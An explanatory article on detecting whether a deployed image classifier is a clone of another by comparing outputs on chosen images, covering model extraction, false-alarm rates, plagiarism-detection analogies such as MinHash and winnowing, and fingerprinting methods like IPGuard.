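# Detecting whether a deployed image classifier is a clone of another by comparing their outputs on the same images

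## What counts as a clone, and what an outside tester can see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or grades of eye disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Gathering labelled pictures and training a network cost money, so companies often keep the weights private and sell access. A customer sends an image over the internet and gets an answer back. But an insider or intruder can still steal the weights, and a customer who sends enough images can train a new model on the answers.

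An owner who suspects that a competitor's service runs on such a copy usually cannot look inside it, but can send the same images to both models and compare their outputs. Researchers call this model fingerprinting. The fingerprint is a set of images together with the original model's outputs on them. Agreement alone does not show copying, because models built independently for the same task also agree on most images and often make the same mistakes.

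On 31 March 2025 the Beijing IP Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, against Yiruike, the company behind the B612 camera app, in a dispute over the copying of a model that transforms selfies. According to the National Law Review, the court protected Douyin's model under competition law, not copyright. The article shows the same selfies side by side, as transformed by Baidu, Douyin and Yiruike. Douyin's model produced pictures rather than labels, but the comparison is still between outputs on the same images, and Baidu's output gives some idea of how much resemblance to expect without copying.

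### One photograph and its scores

The documentation of Keras, a software library for neural networks, includes an example that classifies a photo of an elephant using ResNet50. This classifier was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes. The three highest-ranked classes are Indian elephant (0.827), tusker (0.112) and African elephant (0.061). These numbers are *confidence scores*. In this kind of classifier, they sum to one over all the classes, so the other 997 scores total about 0.0001.

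The *label* is the class with the highest score, here Indian elephant. The *top-3 output* is the three highest-scoring classes in order, with or without their scores, and the *top-k output* is the same for any number k.

The lower ranks are the most useful for tracing a model's origin. Most decent classifiers will rank some sort of elephant first. This network also scores tusker a little under twice as high as African elephant, which is much more distinctive, because another network trained on the same photographs could easily reverse that order.

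Overall accuracy is nearly useless as evidence of cloning. In the Keras table of ready-made models, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 both get 71.3% of ImageNet's validation images right on the first guess, and both have the right class among their top five guesses 90.1% of the time. But VGG16 has 138.4 million weights and MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million, so nobody would take one for a copy of the other. A tester therefore has to compare outputs image by image.

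### Routes to a clone

The *source model* is the classifier that someone may have copied, and the *suspect model* is the deployed classifier under suspicion. A *clone* is a suspect model that was derived from the source model, and there is more than one way to derive it.

The most direct way to clone a classifier is to take its weights, through a break-in or an internal leak. The result is a *leaked copy*, which gives the same answers as the source model on every image unless someone alters it. A thief has good reason to alter it, and can do so with little loss of accuracy by pruning (deleting weights that matter little), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or fine-tuning (training a little further on new pictures). The altered model still counts as a leaked copy. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) calls these altered models variants, and counts only those that lose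 less than 15% of the original's accuracy, in relative terms. The limit makes sense because a thief gains little from a classifier that no longer works.

*Model extraction* copies a model using only its answers, so it needs no break-in. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz describe two steps. The copier sends images to the source model and records its answers, then trains a new network to give the same answers to the same images. The new network can have a different design, and the images need not come from the source model's training set. In one test, the source model sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object with 78.8% accuracy, and a copy trained on its answers to 60,000 images picked at random from the ImageNet collection reached 75.4%. They also copied a commercial service that reads facial characteristics, and put the cost of a reasonable copy at as little as $30.

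The kind of extraction possible depends on what the source model's service returns. If it returns confidence scores, the copier can train on them to obtain a *score clone*. If it returns only the winning class, the copier gets a *label-only clone*. For the elephant photo, the copier would then receive the label "Indian elephant" but no score for "tusker".

That loss of detail costs the copier something, though less than one might hope. Orekondy and colleagues measured it on the same 256-class task:

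| What the source model returned to the copier | Copy's accuracy, relative to the accuracy it reached with full scores |
|---|---|
| Label only | 76–84% |
| Top 2 classes with scores | 91% |
| Top 5 classes with scores | 96% |
| All scores, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

Later attacks do better with labels alone, so withholding scores hinders copying only slightly. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one that reaches about 93% of the source model's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images.

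Extraction can also produce many different copies, because the recorded answers cover only the images the copier sent, and many models fit those answers about equally well. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examined sets of such near-equivalent copies on tabular, medical-imaging and text tasks. Copies that matched the source model about equally often still differed considerably in other respects, including how they treated different groups of people. A tester can therefore expect an extracted clone to resemble the source model over many images, but can't rely on any single image to identify it.

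A tester has to distinguish all of these from an *independent model*, which is a classifier for the same task whose makers used neither the source model's weights nor its outputs. They may have used the same public photographs, network design and training recipe, but that doesn't count as copying.

The basic difference between the two groups is the labels they are trained to predict. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, point out that independent models are trained to predict the true labels, whereas extracted clones are trained to predict the source model's labels, which are not always correct. ResNet50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, so the two sets of labels can differ considerably.

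*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses "independent" only for models trained from scratch without any access to the source model. But many companies fine-tune a publicly available network on their own images. Two companies that start from the same network have not copied each other, so it seems right to call their models independent, though the models may resemble each other just because of that shared starting point.

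### What the tester has to work with

The tester is the source model's owner, or someone working with the owner, and so knows far more about the source model than about the suspect. The tester has the source model's weights and training data, and can query it without limit. The tester can also train clones and independent models to practice on, as Lukas and colleagues did with 18 of each before they built a fingerprint. The tester can only query the suspect, and does not know its network design, how it was copied (if it was) or which images the copier used. *LiteGuard* (2026) starts from the same position, and assumes that the thief may have altered the stolen model before putting it online.

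How much a tester learns from each query depends on what the suspect classifier returns. A single label gives the least information. A ranked list of the top k labels without scores can give more, and Maho and colleagues assume this kind of output, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. With 1,000 classes there are 1,000 possible labels, about 997 million possible ordered top-3 lists and about 990 trillion top-5 lists. Nearly all of those lists would be implausible for any given photo, so the longer lists add some information, but far less than the counts suggest. Full confidence scores give more than lists do. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) also lists access to gradients, which show how the output would shift if the image changed slightly, but a competitor's service is unlikely to offer them.

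Commercial services tend to return only some of their labels and scores. Google Cloud's image classification returns the ten highest-scoring predictions unless the caller asks for a different number. AWS's *DetectLabels*, part of Amazon's image-analysis service, returns labels with a confidence for each, and by default drops every label below 55%. With that default, it would return only "Indian elephant" for the elephant photo. The caller can change the cut-off, so a tester should lower it.

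Unlike ResNet50's scores, Amazon's also need not sum to 100%, because the service scores each label separately. In the documentation's example, one seaside picture gets 98.5% for lighthouse, 79.2% for rock and 75.1% for sea. A tester who compares the two kinds of score without first converting them to a common scale will find differences that have nothing to do with where the models came from.

What a suspect returns is a separate question from what its makers trained it on. A label-only clone is one whose copier got only labels from the source model, which doesn't limit what a tester can get from the clone. It still computes a score for every class, and its operator may publish them all. A score clone or a leaked copy can sit behind a service that returns only one label per image. An operator can change what the service returns in an afternoon without changing how the model was trained.

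### Two hypotheses, two ways to be wrong

The test is a choice between two hypotheses: the suspect is an independent model, or the suspect is a clone. Godinot and colleagues write it in the language of property testing, a branch of computer science about checking large objects from a few samples. Let *h* be the source model, *h′* the suspect and *T* a procedure that outputs 1 for "copy" and 0 for "not a copy". They require that

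- if *h′* = *h*, then *T* outputs 1 with probability above 2/3;
- if *h′* ≠ *h*, then *T* outputs 0 with probability above 2/3.

Two thirds is a minimum, and a tester who needs more certainty before accusing someone of theft can raise it by repeating the test on fresh images and taking a majority vote. The second line is a bigger problem. Read literally, it clears a thief who has pruned the stolen model just enough to change one answer. In practice, the question has to be whether the suspect descends from the source, not whether the two are identical. Yang and colleagues frame it as whether the suspect belongs to the set of models derived from the source or to the set of models trained without it.

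Either answer can be mistaken. A *false alarm* flags an independent model as a clone, and a *missed clone* is a clone that the test lets pass. Most methods boil the comparison down to one number for similarity and flag every suspect above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more clones and also accuses more innocent developers, so a detection rate means little until one knows the false-alarm rate that came with it. Godinot and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 5% and report the share of clones caught there: the *detection rate at 5% false alarms*. With invented counts it works like this:

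| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 80 | 20 (missed clones) | 100 |
| Independent models | 10 (false alarms) | 190 | 200 |

A test that flags 10 of 200 independent models and 80 of 100 clones has a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. Of the 90 models it flags, 10 are independent, which is 11%. That share would be higher if clones were rarer among the models tested, even with the same 5% false positive rate.

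Published methods have produced false alarms. *Holmes* (2025) describes a trial of dataset inference, an established ownership test, on two common networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, fine-tuned on different data. Neither model was derived from the other, but the test identified each as stolen when the other was treated as the original.

How a clone was made greatly affects how often a test detects it. Godinot and colleagues ran six methods with 100 queries each, at a 5% false-alarm rate. All six caught every unaltered leaked copy, but they detected only 46% to 81% of score clones and 7% to 59% of ordinary label-only clones. Flagging suspects at random would catch 5%, so the weakest method barely beat chance on label-only clones.

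Godinot and colleagues say a fingerprint should catch exact copies, catch copies that somebody has altered, avoid flagging independent models, and use few queries. The first requirement is easy to meet, as those results show. The second and third conflict, because a test loose enough to recognize a heavily altered clone is more likely to flag an independent model that happens to be similar. Published methods use from about 100 to as many as 128,000 queries, and sending many unusual queries can disrupt the suspect's service or alert its operator.

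All of this is passive, meaning the owner looks for traits the source model already has and doesn't change the model. Watermarking, the main alternative, adds a mark before release, usually by training the model to give a prearranged response to certain inputs. *UniReFP* (2026) notes that this can make the model less useful and open new security holes. Passive comparison avoids both problems and works on models already in use. However, Godinot and colleagues stress that it has no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms, so the tester has to measure that rate on real independent models.

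## What duplicate detection in documents and source code teaches

Search engines and programming teachers had to detect copying long before anyone sold access to a classifier. Independently written reports of the same football match share many phrases, and students who solve the same exercise on their own write many of the same lines, much as separately trained classifiers give the same answers on many images. Much of what was learned from documents and source code therefore applies to classifiers too, but some of the methods work only when the copy still contains text from the original.

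### Counting shared word sequences

The standard measure of overlap between two texts comes from Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. First, strip out formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Then list every run of *w* consecutive words in each text. These runs overlap, and Broder calls them *shingles*. The *resemblance* of texts A and B is the number of different shingles found in both, divided by the number found in at least one:

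r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Here S(A) is the set of shingles in A. The ratio, also called the Jaccard coefficient, is 0 when the texts share no shingles and 1 when their sets of shingles are the same.

Broder's example compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The first text has three distinct two-word shingles: "a rose", "rose is" and "is a". The second has those three plus "a flower", "flower which" and "which is". The texts share three of the six shingles, so their resemblance is 50%. It is 60% with single words and 43% with three-word shingles. Longer shingles are stricter because changing one word changes every shingle that includes it. Very short shingles ignore word order.

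Broder also defines *containment*, the share of A's shingles that appear in B. The first rose sentence is 100% contained in the second, although their resemblance is only 50%. Containment is the better measure when someone has pasted a short text into a longer one.

Comparing full sets of shingles for every pair of pages on the web would take far too long, so Broder estimates resemblance from small samples. The trick is now called MinHash. Give every shingle a random number, and for each text keep only the smallest number among its shingles. One round for the two rose sentences might look like this:

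| Shingle | Random number | In first text | In second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rose | 41 | yes | yes |
| rose is | 17 | yes | yes |
| is a | 63 | yes | yes |
| a flower | 8 | no | yes |
| flower which | 55 | no | yes |
| which is | 29 | no | yes |

The smallest number is 17 for the first text and 8 for the second, so this round is not a match. The texts match only when the smallest of all six numbers belongs to a shingle they share. Each of the six shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts share three of them, so the chance of a match is 3/6, which equals the resemblance. Over many rounds with fresh random numbers, the fraction of rounds that match gets close to that value.

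The Stanford NLP Group's textbook uses 200 rounds, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for two texts with a true resemblance of 50%. Broder's own version assigns the random numbers once and keeps the 100 or 200 smallest for each text, which take up 300 to 800 bytes. Broder used such samples to sort 30 million web pages into groups with at least 50% resemblance, and found that 12.3 million of the pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997) lists finding violations of intellectual property among the possible uses.

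Someone comparing two classifiers also has to sample, because the number of possible images is practically unlimited. If the tester draws 100 images at random from a large collection, the two models' rate of agreement on them estimates their agreement on the whole collection, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. So measuring how similar two models are takes few images, but it is much harder to decide how much similarity indicates a clone. Broder's 50% threshold doesn't help with that decision, because it was meant to find pages that are roughly the same for any reason.

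### Winnowing and boilerplate

Students who copy code often copy only part of a program, and then rename the variables. MOSS, a free service that many programming courses use to check for this, relies on a method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, describe. It works as follows:

1. Remove differences that shouldn't count, such as spaces and capitals. In program code, replace every variable name with the same symbol.
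2. Take every run of *k* consecutive characters and convert it to a number, called a hash. Identical runs always get the same hash.
3. Slide a window along the list of hashes, *w* at a time. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie.
4. Look up the kept hashes in the other files.

In the paper's example, a short text gives 17 hashes, of which the first seven are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50 and 17. With windows of four, the first window is (77, 74, 42, 17), and the method keeps the smallest hash, 17. The next two windows also contain that 17 and nothing smaller, so they add nothing. From the whole list, the method keeps five hashes: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

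The choice depends only on what is inside the window, so the method keeps the same hashes from a copied passage wherever it is pasted. It always finds shared passages of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters (eight here, with *w* = 4 and *k* = 5) and ignores anything shorter than *k*. An older method, which keeps every hash divisible by a fixed number, has no such guarantee. When Schleimer and colleagues ran it on 500,000 web pages, it kept no hashes from one stretch of more than 29,900 characters, so it would have missed any copying there.

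The value of *k* sets how long a match must be to count. Schleimer and colleagues report from informal trials with MOSS that each kind of document has a sharp threshold for *k*. At that value the reported matches are probably copying, but at a slightly smaller one many obvious false matches appear. Testers of classifiers have no such threshold. If they did, the methods that Godinot and colleagues tried would not have missed so many label-only clones.

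Two programs can share a long passage even if neither was copied from the other. Every student in a class may have started from the same template, and many programs include the same licence notice. MOSS lets the teacher submit such boilerplate separately and then discards all matches to it. It can also ignore any passage that occurs in more than a chosen number of the submitted programs, because a passage that common is probably legitimate. The second filter is more useful for testing classifiers, because the tester has no list of the answers that independent models share but can find them by querying enough of those models.

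A person still has to review the matches that remain. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the home page of MOSS, warns that the service cannot determine why two programs are similar and that its scores do not prove plagiarism. The University of Waterloo tells its course staff to look closely at typos and other mistakes that both students made. This is good advice because there are many ways to misspell a comment, and two students are unlikely to make the same misspelling by chance.

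### Four types of code clone

Software engineers usually sort similar pieces of code into four types. The definitions in the table follow *Functional Clone Detection in Intelligent Software Components* (Farmahinifarahani, 2022), and the last column gives a rough equivalent of each type for classifiers.

| Type | How the two pieces of code differ | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| I | Spacing, layout and comments only | Unaltered leaked copy |
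| II | Also names and fixed values | Leaked copy with renamed classes |
| III | Also some statements changed, added or removed | Leaked copy after pruning, quantization or fine-tuning |
| IV | Different text that does the same thing | Extracted clone |

An extracted clone fits the last row only loosely, because it does not behave exactly like the source model. Orekondy and colleagues' copy of the 256-class model was less accurate than the original, so the two must have disagreed on some images. The larger problem is that an independent model for the same task fits the last row just as well, because Type IV covers any two programs that do the same job, including programs written independently.

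Farmahinifarahani argues that neural networks don't fit these types and proposes new ones. "Carbon copies" give identical outputs on every input. Other pairs are clones in structure (a similar network design), in function, or in both. Like the old types, the new ones are based on how much two models resemble each other, regardless of where they came from. Two ResNet50 networks that strangers trained separately on ImageNet would therefore be clones in both structure and function.

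### Running both programs on the same inputs

Even when two programs share no text, one can run them and compare their outputs. This is the closest thing in software engineering to comparing classifiers. Jiang and Su (2009), in *Automatic mining of functionally equivalent code fragments via random testing*, used this method to search the Linux kernel for pieces of code that do the same thing. Jiang (2009) gives the details in *Scalable Detection of Similar Code*.

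Their tool cuts each function into pieces of at least ten consecutive statements. It treats a variable as an input if the piece reads it before setting it, and as an output if the piece sets it and doesn't use it afterwards. It then runs the pieces on the same random inputs and separates any two whose outputs differ. Pieces that are still together after ten tests count as equivalent.

Jiang and Su tested 830,319 pieces of code this way, which took 189 hours on a computer cluster. After they removed pieces that largely overlapped, 32,996 groups of equivalent code remained. About 58% of the equivalent pieces were written differently from one another, and Jiang and Su think copying and pasting is unlikely to explain them, so most of what this test found in its best-known application was probably not copied.

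The idea of relying on a few random inputs comes from algebra. Two different polynomials of degree 3 in one variable can have the same value at no more than three points, so if two such polynomials agree at a point picked at random from a million, they are almost certainly the same. Ordinary code has no such guarantee. Jiang gives the example of two fragments that differ only in one condition: `input < 23456` versus `input < 23457`. They behave differently only when the input is 23456, and ten random tests will almost never include that number.

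Some of the agreement was also trivial. The largest group had 3,842 pieces of code, and in a typical one the only output was a variable set to the value of an input. Such pieces match because they hardly do anything. Similarly, if two classifiers both correctly label a clear photo of an elephant, their agreement is little evidence that one is a clone of the other.

Programmers still use generated inputs to check whether two programs are equivalent. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) tested code that six language models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, had rewritten without being meant to change its behaviour. Thousands of generated inputs showed that 19% to 35% of the rewritten programs, depending on the case, behaved differently from the originals. The test suites that came with the code missed about 21% of these.

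A single differing output on the same input shows that two programs are not equivalent. When a suspect classifier and the source model label one image differently, that rules out only an unaltered leaked copy, and only if the service passes on the model's labels unchanged. The suspect could still be a fine-tuned leaked copy or an extracted clone, because both will differ from the source model on some images. The tester therefore has to measure how often the two models agree, and again needs a threshold for deciding whether the suspect is a clone.

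### Random noise and 56,355 classifiers

Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, applied this kind of test to neural networks on a large scale. They collected 56,355 saved Keras classifiers from GitHub and sorted them into 6,431 groups by the shape of their inputs and outputs. Some of the classifiers work on tables of numbers instead of images.

They then trained their own reference models to recognise handwritten digits, digits with reversed colours, items of clothing, species of iris and sonar echoes. They compared each reference model with the GitHub models that accepted the same inputs and had the same number of classes. This gave 1,037 comparisons for each of three similarity measures. The main accuracy figures come from those comparisons, not from the whole collection of 56,355.

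The inputs were random noise, 20,000 arrays of numbers between −1 and 1. As pictures, they look like the static on an old television. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes wanted a test that works even when nobody knows what a model is for, so they could not rely on having suitable pictures. They compared the outputs in three ways:

- *Spearman correlation* checks, for each class, whether both models rank the inputs in the same order by score, and then averages over the classes.
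- *Canonical correlation* looks for weighted combinations of one model's scores that closely follow weighted combinations of the other's. It can also compare models with different numbers of outputs.
- *Label overlap* is the share of inputs to which both models give the same label.

For both correlations, a value of 0.2 or more counted as similar, 0.1 or less as dissimilar, and anything between as uncertain. For label overlap, the limits depended on the number of classes. With ten classes, chance would give 10% agreement, and 18% or more counted as similar.

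Label overlap also needed special inputs, because a classifier's labels for noise can be very lopsided. One digit classifier labelled far more of the noise images as 5 than as any other digit, and hardly any as 0 or 8. Two unrelated models that both label most noise as 5 would agree most of the time. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes therefore built a balanced set of noise inputs for this measure. They repeatedly changed 5% of the values in an input and kept the new version only if the reference model gave it the rarest label so far and its scores differed at least slightly from those of every input already in the set.

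The accuracies were 94%, 83% and 76%. The other columns are totals from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect results:

| Measure | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 94% | 962 | 46 | 15 |
| Canonical correlation | 83% | 853 | 69 | 101 |
| Label overlap | 76% | 777 | 15 | 231 |

Label overlap had the lowest accuracy only because it was so often uncertain, and uncertain answers count against accuracy. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for Spearman correlation and 93% for canonical correlation. This is encouraging for a tester who can get only labels from the suspect, although the balanced noise may partly explain the result.

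The method failed on one of the digit-reading reference models, a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters and is a standard design for image classifiers. All but one of the GitHub models in that comparison had a different design. Spearman correlation wrongly rejected 38 models that did the same task as the reference model, canonical correlation wrongly rejected 41, and neither identified any. Label overlap identified 12, missed 5 and was uncertain about 34 of the models it compared.

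Further tests in Farmahinifarahani's dissertation suggest why. A convolutional network and a simpler network both read handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy, yet their Spearman correlation on noise was only 0.08. Two separately trained convolutional networks reached 0.49. A network's response to noise apparently depends heavily on its design, even when its answers on real digits are nearly always right. Someone who extracts a model can choose any design for the copy, so a test on noise could easily miss a real clone.

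For anyone looking for stolen models, the main problem with this study is how it defines a correct answer. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes counted a GitHub model as truly similar if it scored above 65% on the test pictures (or other test data) for the reference model's task, and as dissimilar if it scored below 50%. They left out the few in between. The right answer was therefore "similar" whenever both models did the same task. Flagging an honest developer's digit classifier counted as a successful detection, but an owner searching for clones would call it a false alarm. The 94% measures how well the method recognises a model's task, not how well it detects copying.

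In Farmahinifarahani's dissertation, a pair of digit classifiers trained separately, with the same design and the same training pictures, had a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Another pair, trained on separate halves of the pictures, had a correlation of 0.59. Neither model in either pair was a copy of the other, but both correlations are far above the 0.2 threshold. The dissertation uses this broad sense of "clone" when it reports that 26% of the models in the whole GitHub collection are clones.

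A smaller trial on models with unknown purposes gave mixed results. In a group of 34 models with yes-or-no outputs, the reference model predicted which telephone customers would leave. Spearman correlation identified seven others as similar. Three of them also predicted customer losses, but the other four were about distress in people, so they were errors even by the study's own standard.

In another group, the reference model recognised emotions in faces, and five other models matched it perfectly on the noise. All six almost certainly came from the same file, though several people may well have downloaded it legitimately. Even in a case this clear, the outputs can't show whether anyone did something wrong.

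### How far the analogy with plagiarism goes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *ModelDiff* that different classifiers give similar outputs for an ordinary photo of a cat, even if their makers used completely different data and training methods. Images that every model gets right are boilerplate, like the template code that every student received, and a tester can discard them for the same reason.

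An unusual mistake shared by two classifiers suggests copying, just as a shared typo does in documents. Suppose the source model and the suspect both label a photo of a lighthouse "candle", and none of 50 independent models does. That match is suspicious, and a few dozen more would be very hard to explain without copying. Many testers therefore send images that the source model gets wrong.

But detecting a cloned classifier is somewhat harder than the comparison with student programs suggests. MOSS compares the programs themselves, and there are countless ways to write one, even if the exercise has only one correct result. Someone testing a classifier sees only its outputs, and accurate classifiers often give the same outputs without being clones, just as students who know the material give the same answers on a multiple-choice exam.

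Two unrelated classifiers will agree on many images simply because both are accurate. If each is right on 90% of a set of images, their errors cover at most 20% of the set, so they agree on at least the other 80%, where both are right. Two student programs, however, could both be perfect and share hardly any text beyond the template.

MOSS also shows the teacher the matching passages side by side to judge. A tester who finds 40 shared mistakes has only the images and their wrong labels to examine. Access to the suspect's weights would help identify a leaked copy, but not necessarily an extracted clone. Li and colleagues note that unrelated models often use the same published network design, while a model trained from another's outputs can have a very different structure and different weights.

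An extracted clone also contains no copied text, which undermines the logic of winnowing. Pasting a passage copies all of it, typos included, and the longer the match, the less likely it is to be a coincidence. A clone trained on the source model's answers will repeat only some of the source model's mistakes and will make some of its own.

Shared typos are good evidence of copying because they are arbitrary. A classifier's mistakes usually have causes that may affect other classifiers too. If a photo is blurred, or shows an elephant half hidden behind a truck, many independent models will get it wrong in the same way. Models that different companies trained on the same public dataset can also share mistakes caused by its wrong labels. A shared mistake is therefore weak evidence until the tester has checked how many independent models also make it.

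## Choosing the images to send

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 photos to a source model and a suspect model, and 80 of them are so easy that every decent classifier gets them right. A clone would match the source on those 80 and on 18 of the other 20, for an overall agreement of 98%. An independent model would match on the same 80 and on 8 of the others, for 88%. If all 100 photos were like the harder 20, the figures would be 90% for the clone and 40% for the independent model, which are much easier to tell apart.

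Photos can also be too hard to classify. On a badly blurred picture, the source model's two highest scores might be 0.11 and 0.10. Storing a leaked copy's weights at lower precision could swap them, and the copy would then give a different top label from its source. Maho and colleagues therefore expect very hard images to cause missed clones, just as easy ones cause false alarms.

### Ordinary photographs

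The simplest choice is a random sample of test photos. The tester needs no true labels, no other models and no computation beyond running the source model, but many of the photos will be easy to classify.

A better choice is to send only photos that the source model misclassifies. The tester runs the source model on labelled photos from outside its training set and keeps the mistakes. Collecting 100 mistakes takes about 400 photos if the model is 75% accurate, and about 10,000 if it is 99% accurate. The source model has to process all of these, but the suspect receives only the 100 mistakes. Godinot and colleagues use this method as a baseline and call it the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

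They also prove a lower limit on how often such photos reveal a difference between two models. Let α be the source model's accuracy, α′ the suspect's accuracy, and δ the share of all photos on which their labels differ. On a random photo, the chance of seeing a difference is δ. On a photo that the source model gets wrong, it is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

If the source model and the suspect are each 90% accurate and differ on 15% of photos, they must differ on at least half of the photos the source model gets wrong. Where the source model is right, the two differ only if the suspect is wrong, which happens on at most 10% of all photos. The source model must therefore be wrong on the remaining photos where they differ, which are at least 5% of all photos, and it is wrong on 10% in total.

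The limit also applies to altered clones, since they differ from the source on some photos. It therefore doesn't prove that clones become easier to tell apart from independent models, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

A third option is to mix photos that the source model classifies correctly with photos it misclassifies. Maho and colleagues tried many proportions and used 30% classified correctly and 70% misclassified for most of their work. Like the previous method, this requires only the source model and the true labels.

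The fourth option is to collect many classifiers that other people built for the same task, run them all on a large pool of photos, and keep the photos on which their labels vary most. Maho and colleagues measure this variation by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of models that give a particular label. If 34 of 35 models label a photo "Indian elephant" and one labels it "tusker", the entropy is about 0.19 bits. If the 35 models split evenly among five labels, it is 2.32 bits.

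This is easy for a task like ImageNet, where anyone can download dozens of trained networks. Running 35 of them on 20,000 photos takes 700,000 classifications, which a modern graphics card can do quickly. But for grading eye disease from scans, there may be hardly any models to download.

### A test on 1,046 altered copies

Maho and colleagues compared these options on 35 public ImageNet networks. They altered each network in up to 33 ways, such as pruning it, fine-tuning it, lowering its precision or compressing its input images. They discarded the versions that lost too much accuracy, which left 1,046 variants. They drew the photos from a pool of 20,000 ImageNet test images. In the main tests, the tester saw only each model's top-ranked label.

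They compared each of the 1,081 networks and variants with its own original and with the 34 other originals. That gave 1,081 pairs that a test should flag and 36,754 that it should not. Some of the second group were close relatives, because the 35 networks included several versions of one design, EfficientNet-B0, from separate training runs. The table gives detection rates at 5% false alarms:

| Photos sent | 100 queries | 200 queries |
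|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% right, 70% wrong | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Highest disagreement among known models | 95.2% | 97.6% |

All the clones in this test were altered copies, so these rates don't apply to extracted clones.

A 30/70 mix of 100 photos did as well as 200 random photos. With 200 queries, the high-disagreement photos were hardly better than the mix, so a tester who can't find many other models loses little by using the mix.

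The proportions in the mix don't matter much, as long as it includes both photos the source model got right and photos it got wrong. In a separate run with 100 queries, the detection rate was 88.8% when the source model was right on 15% of the photos, 91.7% at 30% and 89.2% at 50%. It dropped to 0.6% when the source model was right on every photo, and to 0.1% when it was wrong on every photo.

The last figure results from how Maho and colleagues compare answers, and doesn't prove that hard images are useless. When only labels are available, their mutual-information distance depends just on whether each answer is right or wrong. If the source model is wrong every time, its results are all identical and can't correlate with the suspect's. Godinot and colleagues compare the wrong labels, so their method works even when the source model misclassifies every image. A tester therefore has to choose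 the images and the method of comparison together.

The evidence that very hard images add noise is weaker than the evidence against using easy ones. The photos that networks disagreed on most gave the best results, and they are presumably among the hardest in the pool. An altered copy apparently keeps most of its original's odd answers, even on images where 35 good networks disagree.

### Spliced photographs

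A tester with few photos can make more images with CutMix, a technique developed for training classifiers. It pastes a rectangle cut from one photo over part of another. One hundred photos can form 4,950 pairs, and changing the rectangle's size or position can produce many images from each pair.

An image made by pasting part of one picture onto another, such as a lighthouse with an elephant's head over its base, has no single correct label, so two accurate models may label it differently. Making such images takes almost no computation and doesn't require true labels or other models. The fingerprinting method SAC can use them, but it compares models by the correlations between their scores on different images, so the suspect model has to return scores.

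It is hard to say how much the splicing itself contributes. SAC did well in the comparison by Godinot and colleagues, but when they explain that result, they treat SAC as a method based on misclassified images.

Another way to get more images from a small collection is to make many variants of each photo. ZestOfLIME, a method in the same comparison, divides a photo into regions and changes some of them to generate new images. It needs at least 1,000 queries.

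### Images near the decision boundary

The methods described so far select or recombine photos, but the tester can also use the source model's weights to make new images. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), the best-known method of this kind, looks for images near the model's *decision boundary*, the set of images on which two classes tie for the highest score. Two networks can agree on nearly all ordinary photos and still have boundaries in different places.

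The search begins with a photo that the source model assigns to class *i*. The tester picks another class *j*, then changes the pixels step by step to reduce this quantity to zero:

max(0, Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + max(0, Zₜ − Zᵢ)

Each Z is a raw score, before the network converts its scores into numbers that sum to one, and Zₜ is the highest score among classes other than *i* and *j*. The first term is zero when class *j*'s score exceeds class *i*'s by at least *k*, and the second is zero when no third class scores higher than *i*.

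Suppose the photo shows a lighthouse, the target class is "candle" and *k* is 5. At the start, "lighthouse" scores 12 and "candle" scores 3, so the first term is 12 − 3 + 5 = 14. The search can stop when "candle" scores 15 and "lighthouse" scores 10, as long as no other class scores above 10. The source model then labels the image "candle", with "lighthouse" in second place.

The value of *k* sets how far past the boundary the image lies. If *k* is too small, slight changes to a stolen copy will flip the label back. If it is too large, independent models will also classify the image as "candle". Cao and colleagues got their best results when the target was the class to which the source model gave the lowest probability for the original photo.

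The tester needs the source model's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the scores, but needs only labels from the suspect. On an ImageNet network, generating each image took about 76 seconds, or a little over two hours for 100. A standard attack that also tries to keep the changes to the photo small took about 34 hours and gave nearly the same accuracy.

In their own tests, Cao and colleagues separated altered copies from independent models almost perfectly. On ImageNet, ten altered copies gave the expected label for 90% to 100% of the images, and ten networks of other designs did so for at most 1%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest match rate among 15 altered copies was 71%, and the highest among 80 independent models was 9%. Fifty of the 80 had the same design as the source. They did not test extracted clones.

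Maho and colleagues got a much worse result when they tried the method on their 1,046 variants. With 100 queries and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 66.9% of them, fewer than random photos did. It detected every copy with reduced precision, but only 0.5% of those with all layers fine-tuned and 9.2% of those that reduced the number of colours in each incoming image.

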